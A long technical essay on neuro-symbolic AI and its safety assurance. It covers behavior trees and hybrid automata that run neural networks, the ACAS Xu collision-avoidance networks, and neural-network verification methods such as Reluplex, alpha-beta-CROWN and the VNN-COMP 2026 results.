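The best-known case against building in symbolic structure is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that make use of more computation have been the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin", citing chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. On this view, hand-written rules may help for a while, but a larger learning system later does better without them.

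Sutton repeated the message in a lecture at MIT in May 2026. He wants to build as little human knowledge as possible into the mind of an AI agent, so that its intelligence grows from experience, the student newspaper The Tech (2026) reported. An article on the economics website Econlib extends the argument to language. Older language programs relied on linguistic rules and symbolic structure, while GPT-3 and its successors use generic designs trained on vast amounts of text, and their performance has improved more reliably with scale than with clever design.

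Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a hard reading of Sutton's lesson from a soft one. The hard reading is that scale is all anyone needs. The soft reading is only that methods relying on computation have outperformed methods relying on human knowledge in the past. That record is a good reason to bet against handwritten rules, but it doesn't prove that they will always do worse. Rogers also asks whose knowledge is involved. This is a fair question for language models, which may contain few handwritten rules of grammar but still depend on human knowledge because they learn from text that people wrote.

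Lean does not fit neatly into either side's argument. Sutton counts search, along with learning, among the methods that benefit from more computation. Lean's kernel contains no guidance about which proofs are promising and only rules out invalid steps, much as the rules of Go rule out illegal moves, so there is no obvious reason a larger network would make it redundant. Mathlib, by contrast, consists of definitions and theorems that people added, and Alpöge's proof builds directly on it. It looks like the sort of human knowledge that Sutton would leave out, but the strongest systems have so far benefited from it.

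d'Avila Garcez faces a further difficulty that has nothing to do with Sutton. His version of the third wave depends on extracting symbolic rules from trained networks, and he admits that this is the main bottleneck. For large language models he calls the task daunting, "if not impossible". d'Avila Garcez and Lamb had already noted that when researchers extract rules separately from each layer of a deep network, the losses of accuracy can compound. That is the same accumulation of errors that the symbols were meant to stop.

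His answer is to run his cycle of extraction and retraining in small steps, on parts of a network that is still in training. Scaling up would then mean repeating the cycle more often instead of adding parameters. In his example, a system learns from pictures of block towers that if X is taller than Y and Y is taller than Z, then X is taller than Z. The same rule holds for the sizes of handwritten digits, so the system could reuse it there and need fewer examples.

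The mathematical results of 2026 offer little support for this cycle, because none is known to have come from rules extracted from a network. They fit the hybrid design better, since Lean accepts or rejects what a network proposes. The third claim is therefore better supported for hybrids than for systems that translate between networks and rules. Controllers like the drone's are also hybrids, but unlike Lean, the drone's rules usually carry out the network's answer without checking it.

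### From readable rules to assurance

DARPA itself connected neuro-symbolic design with safety in June 2022, when it announced a program called Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, or ANSR (DARPA, 2022). According to the announcement, learning systems lack transparency and robustness, while engineers can give assurances about symbolic systems, but these cope badly with real-world uncertainty. ANSR was to develop hybrids that avoid both problems.

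DARPA's program description, *ANSR*, explains why existing safeguards were not enough. Engineers who find a defect in a network can do little to fix it except retrain the network, and that may not work. They can also add a monitor that switches to a safe fallback when something looks wrong. This keeps the machine safe, but if the network triggers the fallback too often, the machine never completes its mission.

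DARPA counts a system as trustworthy if it withstands disturbances, including deliberate attacks, has a framework that gathers and analyzes different kinds of evidence about safety and risk, and behaves predictably with respect to some specification. *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) lists the teams DARPA chose, among them SRI International, Vanderbilt University, the University of California, Berkeley, and Collins Aerospace for the work on assurance. The plan had three phases, starting in computer games and ending with a live exercise in which a fully autonomous system would carry out a surveillance mission.

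The fourth claim is a hypothesis in the program's description, where DARPA "posits" that hybrid algorithms will generalize to new situations and provide evidence for assurance. This evidence may include formal proofs, but simulations can also contribute, so a system could be trustworthy in DARPA's sense without a proof that it is safe.

Supporters often appeal to readability, since people can inspect rules in a way that they cannot inspect weights. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb concede that a large collection of rules may be no easier to understand than a large network. They mention random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Each tree is a readable series of yes-or-no questions, but hardly anyone can follow a whole forest. They reply that a symbolic system can at least show which rules led to a particular decision. This is useful after an accident, but a trace of one decision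 covers only one case, as a test does. Provably sound rule extraction would cover more, but the computation it requires usually grows exponentially, so researchers often settle for measuring fidelity.

Proving something correct is different from making it readable. Several programs have checked that every line of the Riemann proof follows published rules, yet mathematicians may need years to understand why it works. The drone's rules, by contrast, fit on a page, but reading them doesn't reveal whether the drone will hit an obstacle, because that also depends on the network and the plant. Someone has to prove properties of those parts too, and it is an open question how much the readable rules make that easier.

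## Hierarchical controllers that run neural networks

In a hierarchical controller, a symbolic level selects which lower-level component acts at each moment. In the drone's controller, the rules are the symbolic level, and the network is one of the components they can select. One network is enough for the grid, but the same kind of controller can run dozens.

### Modes and hybrid automata

The simplest symbolic level is a state machine, which consists of a finite list of modes and rules for switching between them. Suppose a delivery drone has one network for cruising and another for landing. Its controller has two modes, "cruise" and "land". In each mode, it sends the sensor readings to that mode's network and the network's output to the motors. When the battery falls to 20%, the controller switches from "cruise" to "land". Write q for the mode, x for the sensor readings, N[q] for the network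 that belongs to mode q, and δ for the switching rules:

aₜ = N[qₜ](xₜ), and then qₜ₊₁ = δ(qₜ, xₜ)

Such a controller can fail even if both networks perform their own tasks well. For example, it may switch to the landing network while the drone is flying faster than it ever did in that network's training.

These equations leave out the drone's motion between one decision and the next. A hybrid automaton includes it. (The word "hybrid" here refers to the mix of discrete switches and continuous motion, not to the mix of networks and symbols.) Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, define such a system by its starting states and the following parts:

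- a finite set of modes and a finite number of continuous variables, such as position and speed;
- for each mode, a differential equation ẋ = f(x, u), which gives the variables' rate of change under the command u;
- for each mode, an invariant, which here means a condition that holds as long as the system stays in that mode;
- for each transition between modes, a guard, which is the condition that allows the transition;
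- for each transition, a reset, which can give variables new values.

A controller that runs its network once a second fits this definition if the automaton has a clock c with ċ = 1. The motor command u stays constant between network calls. Both modes have the invariant c ≤ 1, and every transition has c = 1 in its guard, so the automaton must make a transition exactly once a second. The reset sets c to 0 and u to the output of the new mode's network. From "cruise", the transition leads back to "cruise" if the battery is above 20% and to "land" otherwise.

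The motion between calls matters for safety. If calls are one second apart, a drone flying at 10 meters per second covers 10 meters between them, so a model that records its position only at each call could miss a collision with a wall.

Networks can also model the plant. *A Data-Driven Hybrid Automaton Framework to Modeling Complex Dynamical Systems* (2023) gives each mode its own network, which predicts how the system will evolve but does not control it.

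### How a behavior tree runs

State machines become unwieldy as they grow, because n modes can have n(n − 1) transitions between them, which is 20 for five modes and 380 for twenty. Behavior trees avoid this growth because their structure determines what runs next. Serbinowska and colleagues say this is partly why behavior trees have displaced handwritten state machines in robotics. Behavior trees came from video games, where the developers of Halo 2 used them to control enemies. Ingrand (2025) mentions in *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* that Nav2, a popular navigation system for robots, now runs on them.

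A behavior tree does nothing until it receives a tick, a signal that starts one run from the root. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017), a textbook, describes ticks as arriving at a given frequency. Each node that the tick reaches returns one of three statuses to its parent:

- success, if the node has achieved its goal or its condition is true;
- failure, if it cannot achieve the goal or its condition is false;
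- running, if it needs more time.

The leaves do the actual work. A check tests a condition and returns success or failure. An action can also change variables, and it can return any of the three statuses. The nodes above the leaves control the order:

- A sequence runs its children from left to right as long as they succeed. At the first failure or running, it stops and returns that status. If all its children succeed, it returns success.
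- A selector, which some authors call a fallback, runs its children from left to right as long as they fail. At the first success or running, it stops and returns that status. If all its children fail, it returns failure.

Parallel nodes run all their children, and decorators modify the behavior of their single child, for instance by swapping success and failure.

Suppose a selector has two children. The left child is a sequence of the check "battery low?" and the action "land", and the right child is the action "fly to the target". While the battery is fine, the check fails, so the sequence fails and the selector runs "fly to the target", which returns running for many ticks. Once the battery is low, the check succeeds and "land" returns running, so the selector stops ticking "fly to the target". A running action that receives no tick aborts, as *A Toolchain to Design, Execute, and Monitor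 Robots Behaviors* (2021) explains, so the tree switches from flying to landing without an explicit transition between them.

The switch works only if the selector restarts from its leftmost child at every tick. Ingrand distinguishes such reactive nodes from nodes with memory, which continue with the child that was running last time. Memory caused the battery fault that Serbinowska and colleagues found in another group's drone controller, because a sequence resumed its running child and skipped the battery checks. Software libraries also differ in which kind of node they call simply a "sequence", so a proof for one library may not hold for another.

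### Memory and the outside world

The nodes of a tree share a memory called the blackboard, whose variables change only when a leaf writes to them. Everything outside the tree belongs to the environment. For the drone, the last action is a blackboard variable, while the positions of the drone and the target are environment variables.

Serbinowska and colleagues assume that environment variables change only between ticks. They also assume that every node returns a status instantly, so a leaf that has to wait for a long calculation returns running. Each tick is then a calculation on a frozen picture of the world. Write b for the blackboard and e for the environment:

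bₜ₊₁ ∈ T(bₜ, eₜ), and then eₜ₊₁ ∈ E(bₜ₊₁, eₜ)

T stands for one full run through the tree, and E for the world's response. Separating the two steps is exact on the grid, because the drone moves one square and then waits. A real drone keeps moving while its computer works. If a tick takes 20 milliseconds and the drone flies at 10 meters per second, its position reading is out of date by 20 centimeters at the end of the tick. Ignoring this movement is reasonable if the obstacles are meters away, but not if the drone is passing through a narrow doorway.

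### One tick of the drone's tree

The drone's tree has five nodes:

- the root, a selector
  - the target sequence
    - "need a new target?", a check
    - "request a target", an action
  - "move", an action that calls the network

The blackboard holds the last action and a marker that is true if the tree has just requested a target. Suppose the drone is in column 3, row 2, the target is in column 7, row 2, the last action was "right", and the marker is false. The tick then runs as follows:

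| Step | Active node | What happens | Status returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Root | Starts its first child | none yet |
| 2 | Target sequence | Starts its first child | none yet |
| 3 | "Need a new target?" | The drone is not at the target, and the last action was not "stay put" | failure |
| 4 | Target sequence | Stops, so "request a target" does not run | failure |
| 5 | Root | Starts its second child | none yet |
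| 6 | "Move" | Sets the marker to false, runs the network on (3, 2, 7, 2) and stores its answer, "right" | success |
| 7 | Root | Ends the tick | success |

Between ticks, the environment moves the drone to column 4. Three more ticks like this one bring it to the target.

On the next tick, "need a new target?" succeeds, so the sequence goes on to "request a target". This action sets the marker to true, stores "stay put" as the last action and returns running. The sequence and the root also return running, and the network does not run. The environment then picks a new target.

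On the tick after that, the last action is "stay put", which would normally make the check succeed, but doesn't while the marker is true. Without the marker, the tree would request another target on every tick, and the drone would never move again.

### Two ways for a leaf to use a network

Serbinowska and colleagues define a neuro-symbolic behavior tree as a behavior tree in which at least one leaf uses a neural network, either to determine the status it returns or to set a blackboard variable. They illustrate both uses with a tree that checks a list of numbers. The list passes if the number in position i is prime exactly when i itself is prime. A small network, trained on the integers from 0 to 9, takes one integer and outputs "prime" or "not prime". The tree is a sequence of three leaves, and each tick deals with one position:

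1. Run the network on i, write the answer to the blackboard and return success.
2. Run the network on the number in position i. Return success if the answer matches the one on the blackboard, and failure if it does not.
3. Move on to the next position. Return success only if i was the last one.

Suppose the network wrongly classifies 1 as prime, and position 1 holds the number 4. The first leaf writes "prime". The second leaf gets "not prime" for 4, so it returns failure, and the sequence stops before the third leaf can move on. The next tick starts at position 1 again, and the network gives the same answers, so the tree stays at position 1 forever, although nothing is wrong with the list up to that point.

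A network that determines a status immediately affects which node runs next, because the parent node uses the status to select it. For example, if a camera network wrongly classifies the landing area as clear, the tree may start the landing action within the same tick.

When a network writes to a variable, it can affect the tree on a later tick. The drone's "move" action returns success whatever the network outputs, so the output doesn't change the path through the tree for the rest of that tick. But the output stays on the blackboard, and "need a new target?" reads it on the next tick. If the network wrongly outputs "stay put", the tree requests a new target one tick later, even though the drone could have reached the old one. A proof about the tree has to consider every output that a network may have left on the blackboard, as well as those it may give on the current tick.

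The definition also covers trees in which a leaf calls a network as large as a language model, although such a model has far too many possible inputs to list. *Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents* (2024) describes Dendron, a software library that organizes language-model agents using the same three statuses and a blackboard.

Serbinowska and colleagues proved in earlier work that behavior trees, even without a neural network, can compute everything a Turing machine can if the blackboard can store integers of any size. No program can answer every question about such trees, so the researchers' verification tool accepts only a restricted language.

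### ACAS Xu: 45 networks that take turns

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories to its own aircraft: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn by 3 degrees per second.

The original design looks up the best advisory in a table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. A thinned-out version still needs more than 2 gigabytes, but the limit for older, already certified aircraft computers is about 120 megabytes. The researchers trained a single network with about 600,000 weights and biases to imitate the table. The network needed 2.4 megabytes,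 but computing an advisory took 50 times as long as with the table. This was too slow because the system may have to handle 30 intruders at once, which can require running the network hundreds of times in the second between advisories.

They solved the problem by dividing the table into 45 parts and training a small network on each. Only one small network has to run for each situation, and this made the system about 3% faster than the table. Two quantities determine which network runs:

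- the previous advisory, which has five possible values;
- the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, for which there are nine settings: 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds.

The networks that researchers usually verify, described in *Reluplex* (2017), have five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, which comes to 13,305 weights and biases. (Julian and colleagues report layers of 45 neurons.) The inputs are the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading and the two aircraft's speeds. The outputs are scores for the five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Write a for the advisory, τ for the time until the loss of vertical separation, and z for the five inputs:

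aₜ = the advisory with the lowest score in N[aₜ₋₁, τₜ](zₜ)

The formula contains the advisory twice, as the result of this step and as part of the choice of network, so each advisory helps select the network that produces the next one. Suppose both aircraft are at the same altitude, so τ is 0. The network for "clear of conflict" runs first and outputs "weak left", so the network for "weak left" runs one second later. If that network outputs "strong left", the network for "strong left" runs next.

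The designers included the previous advisory to keep the system from reversing its advice. *Reluplex* reports that the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the last advisory, and may keep advising a turn even if the intruder is far away. The same aircraft positions and speeds can therefore lead to different advisories, depending on what the system advised a second earlier. A proof about the network for "weak left" covers only moments that follow a "weak left" advisory.

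This feedback already existed with the single large network, which received the previous advisory as one of its seven inputs. With 45 networks, an advisory now determines which set of weights the system uses next, so a proof about a whole encounter has to follow the switches between networks.

Serbinowska and colleagues write ACAS Xu as a behavior tree, restricted to aircraft at the same altitude, which leaves five networks. The root is a selector with five sequences under it. Each sequence has a check, such as "was the last advisory weak left?", and an action that runs the matching network and overwrites the advisory on the blackboard. The action always returns success. Otherwise, the selector would go on to the next sequence, whose check would read the new advisory, and a second network might run in the same tick.

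The whole system, including the aircraft, is also a hybrid automaton with the five advisories as modes. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, where they show that the system can let aircraft collide, describe the motion between advisories. If v is the aircraft's speed, φ its heading and u the turn rate that the advisory sets, then

ẋ = v cos φ,  ẏ = v sin φ,  φ̇ = u

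The aircraft follows these equations for one second, and then the next network runs. Each advisory affects that network's inputs by changing the aircraft's path during that second, and it also helps determine which network receives them.

### Adding a learned controller to a tree with guarantees

In both the drone's tree and ACAS Xu, the symbolic level carries out whatever the network outputs. Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, arrange the tree so that its guarantees hold however badly the network behaves. They start from a conventional controller, based on a mathematical model of the plant, that provably reaches the goal but may be inefficient. A learned controller may do the job at a lower cost, but nobody has proved anything about it. Their tree contains both:

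- a sequence
  - the safety controller
  - a selector
    - "cost too high?", a check
    - the learned controller
  - the model-based controller

The safety controller returns success if the system is inside a chosen region S, well away from danger. Otherwise it returns running and steers the system back to S. Inside S, the tick passes to the selector, which first checks whether the cost so far, such as the time used, has reached a limit. The check fails while the cost is below the limit, and the learned controller acts. Once the cost reaches the limit, the check succeeds, so the selector succeeds and the sequence moves on to the model-based controller. The sequence also moves on if the learned controller reaches the goal, and the model-based controller then keeps the system there.

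The guarantee depends on four conditions:

1. Unless the system reaches the goal first, the cost reaches its limit within a fixed time T and stays there. Elapsed time meets this condition automatically.
2. From every state that is not already unsafe, the safety controller brings the system into S within a time τ₁, without passing through an unsafe state.
3. There is a region B from which the model-based controller reaches the goal within a time τ₂, without leaving B on the way.
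4. S consists of exactly B and the goal region.

If all four hold, the system never enters an unsafe state and reaches the goal within T + τ₁ + τ₂, whatever the network's weights. Until time T, the learned controller may do anything, because the safety controller takes over whenever the system leaves S. At time T the system may be outside S, and returning takes at most τ₁. It is then in B or at the goal, so the model-based controller needs at most τ₂ more.

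Without the fourth condition, the system might never reach the goal. If S were smaller than B, the model-based controller's route to the goal might lead out of S. The safety controller would steer the system back, the model-based controller would set out again, and this could go on forever. If S were larger than B, the model-based controller might have to start in a state from which it cannot reach the goal. Sprague and Ögren acknowledge that an exact match may be hard to achieve and verify, so they also describe a version with two regions, a small one inside B and the goal region, and a large one around them. The safety controller starts when the system leaves the large region and stops only when the system reaches the small one.

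Their example is a cart on a track that has to swing a pole upright. The learned controller is a network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons, trained on 354,918 examples from swings that use as little effort as possible. The safety controller has to act before the cart is too fast to stop. Let the track extend a distance L from the center on each side, and let u be the cart's greatest acceleration, which is the same for braking. Stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2u). If the cart is halfway to the end, L/2 remains, so it can still stop if

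v²/(2u) ≤ L/2, that is, v ≤ √(uL)

The safety controller takes over from the learned controller as soon as the cart is more than L/2 from the center or moving faster than √(uL). The model-based controller may use the whole track, because other researchers had already proved that it keeps the cart within the limits.

The proof depends on the accuracy of the equations for the cart. If the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, or the computer reacts late, the second condition can fail, and the cart may hit the end of the track. The design still avoids the weakness DARPA saw in ordinary safety monitors, because the time limit ensures that the model-based controller eventually completes the task.

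The design also requires a conventional controller that can complete the task without the network, so that the network only makes the system more efficient. For the drone, this controller could be the A* algorithm. For ACAS Xu, the obvious candidate is the lookup table, but the networks exist because the table does not fit on the aircraft's computer. A proof that ACAS Xu is safe must therefore account for what the networks compute.

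## Verifying a neural network on its own

The drone's network has only 10,000 possible inputs, so a computer can prove facts about it by trying them all. An ACAS Xu network takes five continuous quantities, such as the distance to the intruder, so a verifier has to reason about whole ranges of inputs at once. Write N for the network, X for the inputs that count and Y for the acceptable outputs. The question is then whether

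N(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

One much-studied ACAS Xu property, as Bak and Tran quote it, begins "if the intruder is directly ahead and is moving towards the ownship", and requires a turn. (The ownship is the aircraft that carries the system.) X contains all encounters of this kind. The lowest score wins, so Y contains every list of scores in which some turn scores lower than "clear of conflict":

min(weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right) < clear of conflict

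For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness, which avoids the need to define a cat. Take one photo x₀ that the network labels "cat". Every image that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel must get the same label. If N_k(x) is the score for label k, and the highest score wins, then

if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then N_cat(x) > N_k(x) for every other label k

The altered panda that a network took for a gibbon is a counterexample to a property of this kind.

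Each property depends on the sign of a single number. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, state the general task as proving F(x) > 0 for every x in a box, where a box sets a lower and an upper limit for each input. For the turn property, F is the score of "clear of conflict" minus the lowest score of any turn. A few extra neurons can compute the minimum, because min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

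### Why it is already hard

A ReLU neuron is active when it passes its input on unchanged and inactive when it outputs zero. Fixing which neurons are active reduces the whole network to a single linear function, which a verifier can check quickly with linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints. The limits on the network's inputs determine the state of some neurons in advance, and the remaining n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there would be up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, if the input limits determined none of them.

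A cleverer method might avoid most of these combinations, but probably not for every network. *Reluplex* proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network could also be used to solve many other hard problems quickly, including the logic problems that satisfiability solvers work on. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

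Verification is linked to logic puzzles because a ReLU network can encode them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the condition "a or b or not c" becomes the neuron ReLU(c − a − b), which gives 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. The inputs must also be exactly 0 or 1, which two more neurons per variable can check. For a between 0 and 1, the expression ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only when a is 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these expressions zero. Ladner and colleagues report that the annual competition, VNN-COMP, uses 100 networks that encode puzzles in a similar way, and that half of the puzzles are solvable.

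NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and trained networks are often easier. The algorithm in *Reluplex* extends linear programming to ReLU neurons and splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to decide the rest. Proving the turn property for 42 of the ACAS Xu networks took about 1,240 splits per network and nearly eight hours in total. Z3 and CVC4, two of the best-known general-purpose solvers, solved none of eight simpler test problems within four hours each, while the *Reluplex* algorithm solved each in at most 93 seconds.

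### Bounds and branches

Today's fastest verifiers start from bounds instead of cases. Consider a tiny network with two hidden neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

For x in [−1, 1], one of the terms ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) is always zero and the other equals |x|, so their sum y lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a verifier has to prove that y is at most 1.5 using interval bounds, the simplest form of bound propagation. It computes a range of [0, 1] for each term and adds them to get [0, 2], which is too wide to prove the property. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time, but the verifier can't rule this out because it stores a separate range for each neuron and doesn't record that both depend on x.

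The remedy is to split the inputs at x = 0 and compute the bounds again for each half:

- If x is in [0, 1], then ReLU(x) is in [0, 1] and ReLU(−x) is 0, so y is in [0, 1].
- If x is in [−1, 0], then ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is in [0, 1], so y is in [0, 1].

Both ranges stay below 1.5, and together the halves cover every input, so the proof is complete. This procedure is called branch-and-bound. If a part remains undecided, the verifier splits it again, and it also tests single inputs to look for a counterexample. For example, testing x = 1 would immediately disprove the property "y is at most 0.9", which no amount of splitting could prove.

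The bounds depend on where the input range is cut. If the cut is at x = 0.5, the larger part runs from −1 to 0.5, and interval bounds give [0, 1.5] for it. This is too loose to prove that y is at most 1.2, which a cut at 0 proves immediately.

Splitting the inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs produces 32 parts, but a photo can have 150,000 input values, and halving the range of each would produce far too many parts to check. For large networks, verifiers therefore usually split on a neuron, with one branch assuming it is active and the other assuming it is inactive.

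### Linear relaxation and alpha-beta-CROWN

Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. Instead of a range, a verifier can store two straight lines for each neuron, one below its true output and one above. This is a linear relaxation. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, z runs from −1 to 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. Using it for both neurons gives

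y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x cancels out because the lines, unlike the ranges, show how each neuron depends on x. The verifier has proved, without any splits, that y is at most 1.

The lower bound depends on the choice of slopes. Slope 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second give y ≥ x, which allows y to be as low as −1. Equal slopes give y ≥ 0, which is exact. The "alpha" in the name of the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN refers to these slopes. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains that the verifier tunes them with gradient methods, much as training tunes weights.

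Passing the lines through all the layers produces one linear function that lies below F everywhere in the box. Its minimum over the box is easy to find because it occurs where every input with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and every input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit. If this minimum is above zero, the property holds.

For most networks, the lines leave gaps between the bounds and the true values. Even in the example, the upper bound at x = 0 is 1 although y is 0 there, and such gaps add up over many layers. So alpha-beta-CROWN also splits the problem into branches, and it uses beta to tighten the bounds within them. Suppose a branch assumes that a neuron is active, so its input z is at least 0. The box of inputs has not changed, and simple bound propagation cannot make full use of the assumption. But for any β ≥ 0, F − βz is no greater than F wherever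 z ≥ 0. A lower bound on F − βz over the whole box is therefore also a lower bound on F in this branch, and the verifier looks for the β that makes this bound highest. These calculations suit graphics processors, and Li and colleagues report that one processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at the same time.

### How far the tools have come

In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, 13 tools competed on 3,373 problems about 467 networks. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

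ACAS Xu is no longer much of a challenge. Three tools solved all 186 problems about its networks, finding that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47. The time limit was 116 seconds per problem, and alpha-beta-CROWN often needed about two seconds. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

The winner's results on six of the 24 sets of problems, taken from Ladner and colleagues, vary widely:

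| Networks | Weights and biases | What the tools had to check | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advisories in given kinds of encounter | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same label for reworded sentences | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Local robustness | 18 of 18 |
| Mid-sized image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Local robustness | 160 of 200 |
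| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Local robustness | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Local robustness | 123 of 200 |

Other sets concern monotonicity (a larger input must give a larger output), limits on prediction errors, and conditions that help show a controller is stable.

The overall figure of 94% somewhat overstates how well verifiers do, because the tiny sentence classifiers account for almost a third of all problems. Without them, the figure is 91%. Neither figure predicts how a verifier would do on a new network, because the people who propose the problems choose which to include and often leave out those that are too easy.

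A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every problem about VGG-16 but failed on more than a third of those about vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. This is partly because transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU, and partly because the proposers had removed the transformer problems that a basic bounding method or a standard attack could settle. On the traffic-sign networks, all 36 solved cases were counterexamples, and no tool proved any of the networks robust around any of the chosen images.

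### Wrong verdicts

The tool ACT reported that all 200 transformer properties hold, far more than the winner could prove. It received full marks, but its answers could still be wrong. The organizers penalize a false "holds" only if they know the answer or another tool finds a counterexample, and the proposers had removed most cases where an attack could find one. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

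Rounding can cause wrong verdicts. The mathematics above assumes exact real numbers, but computers usually store about 7 or 16 significant digits. In the shorter format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so then subtracting 16,777,216 leaves 0, while subtracting first leaves 1. Different processors add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on each.

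This caused problems in the 2025 competition. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but satisfied it on another. They scored the results twice, first strictly and then accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. Excluding SobolBox, a tool whose "holds" verdicts are not proofs, the same set of answers contained 7 wrong answers under the strict scoring and 58 under the second.

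For 2026, the organizers changed the rule. A counterexample's input must now meet the precondition exactly. If its output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organizers do not use the counterexample as evidence that another tool's proof is false. They also specified which software runs the networks. This makes the scoring repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues concede that it does not settle in general whether a borderline counterexample is valid.

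Ordinary programming mistakes can do more damage. The 2026 organizers counted 1,135 wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Of these, 955 came from one new tool, Agate, whose developer blames a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. SoundnessBench gives better evidence about established tools, because its designers hid counterexamples where standard attacks tend to miss them. On the 60 SoundnessBench problems, NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, received 8 penalties, and alpha-beta-CROWN received one.

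So "sound" usually describes a verifier's mathematics, and the program that implements it may not be sound. *Reluplex* reports monitoring the accumulated rounding error and correcting it when it grew too large, but does not claim that this guaranteed soundness. Exact arithmetic would have made the program at least ten times slower. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The organizers' long-term aim is for every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel does for mathematics. Until then, a property deserves more trust when it holds by a wide margin.

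### What a proof covers

Even a correct proof shows only that a network satisfies the property as written, and that property may be wrong. One property in *Reluplex* required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. The verifier found counterexamples in 35 networks. The researchers then decided that this behavior was acceptable, given the networks' bias toward the previous advisory, so the fault was in the property.

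The proof also covers only one network at a time. Another set of problems in VNN-COMP comes from a database program in which one network's prediction selects the next network to run. The tools could not readily handle this switch, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace the separate networks and the switch between them. Results about the replacement do not carry over to the original. ACAS Xu also switches between networks, but its 186 problems treat each network separately.

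Finally, the proof covers a single run of the network, on inputs from the chosen region. For the turn property, *Reluplex* defines "directly ahead" as 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and at most 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) to either side. The intruder must also be flying almost straight at the ownship, with both aircraft moving at 960 feet per second or more. At these speeds, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second and cross the 300-foot band in less than a sixth of a second. Since the network gives one advisory per second, two aircraft can pass through the entire region between runs.

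## Why a proof about the network is not a proof about the system

Suppose an aircraft flies at 500 feet per second toward a fixed obstacle 5,000 feet ahead and must stay at least 500 feet away from the obstacle. Once a second, one of two networks turns the aircraft by 3 degrees, and the aircraft then flies straight until the next turn. Network A runs if the last turn was to the left, and it always outputs "right". Network B runs if the last turn was to the right, and it always outputs "left". Both networks satisfy the property "if an obstacle is ahead, command a turn", and a verifier could quickly prove this for each.

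If the last turn was to the left, A runs and the heading becomes 3 degrees to the right. Then B runs and turns the aircraft back to 0 degrees, A runs again, and so on. In ten seconds the aircraft spends five seconds flying straight ahead and five on a heading of 3 degrees, so it moves to the side by

5 × 500 × sin 3° ≈ 131 feet

By then it has also covered almost all of the 5,000 feet, so it is well inside the danger circle. If it had turned the same way every second, it would never have come closer than about 1,350 feet.

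Either network would therefore have avoided the obstacle if it had run every time. The fault is in the switching, and a verifier that checks this property on one network at a time can't detect it.

### What the question about the system adds

"If an obstacle is ahead, command a turn" is an open-loop property, because it concerns the inputs and outputs of a single run of a network. "The aircraft never comes within 500 feet of the obstacle" is a closed-loop property. With N for the network, C for the whole controller, P for the plant and s for the state, the two questions are:

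- open loop: is N(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X?
- closed loop: if s₀ is an allowed start and sₜ₊₁ ∈ P(sₜ, C(sₜ)) at every step, is every sₜ safe?

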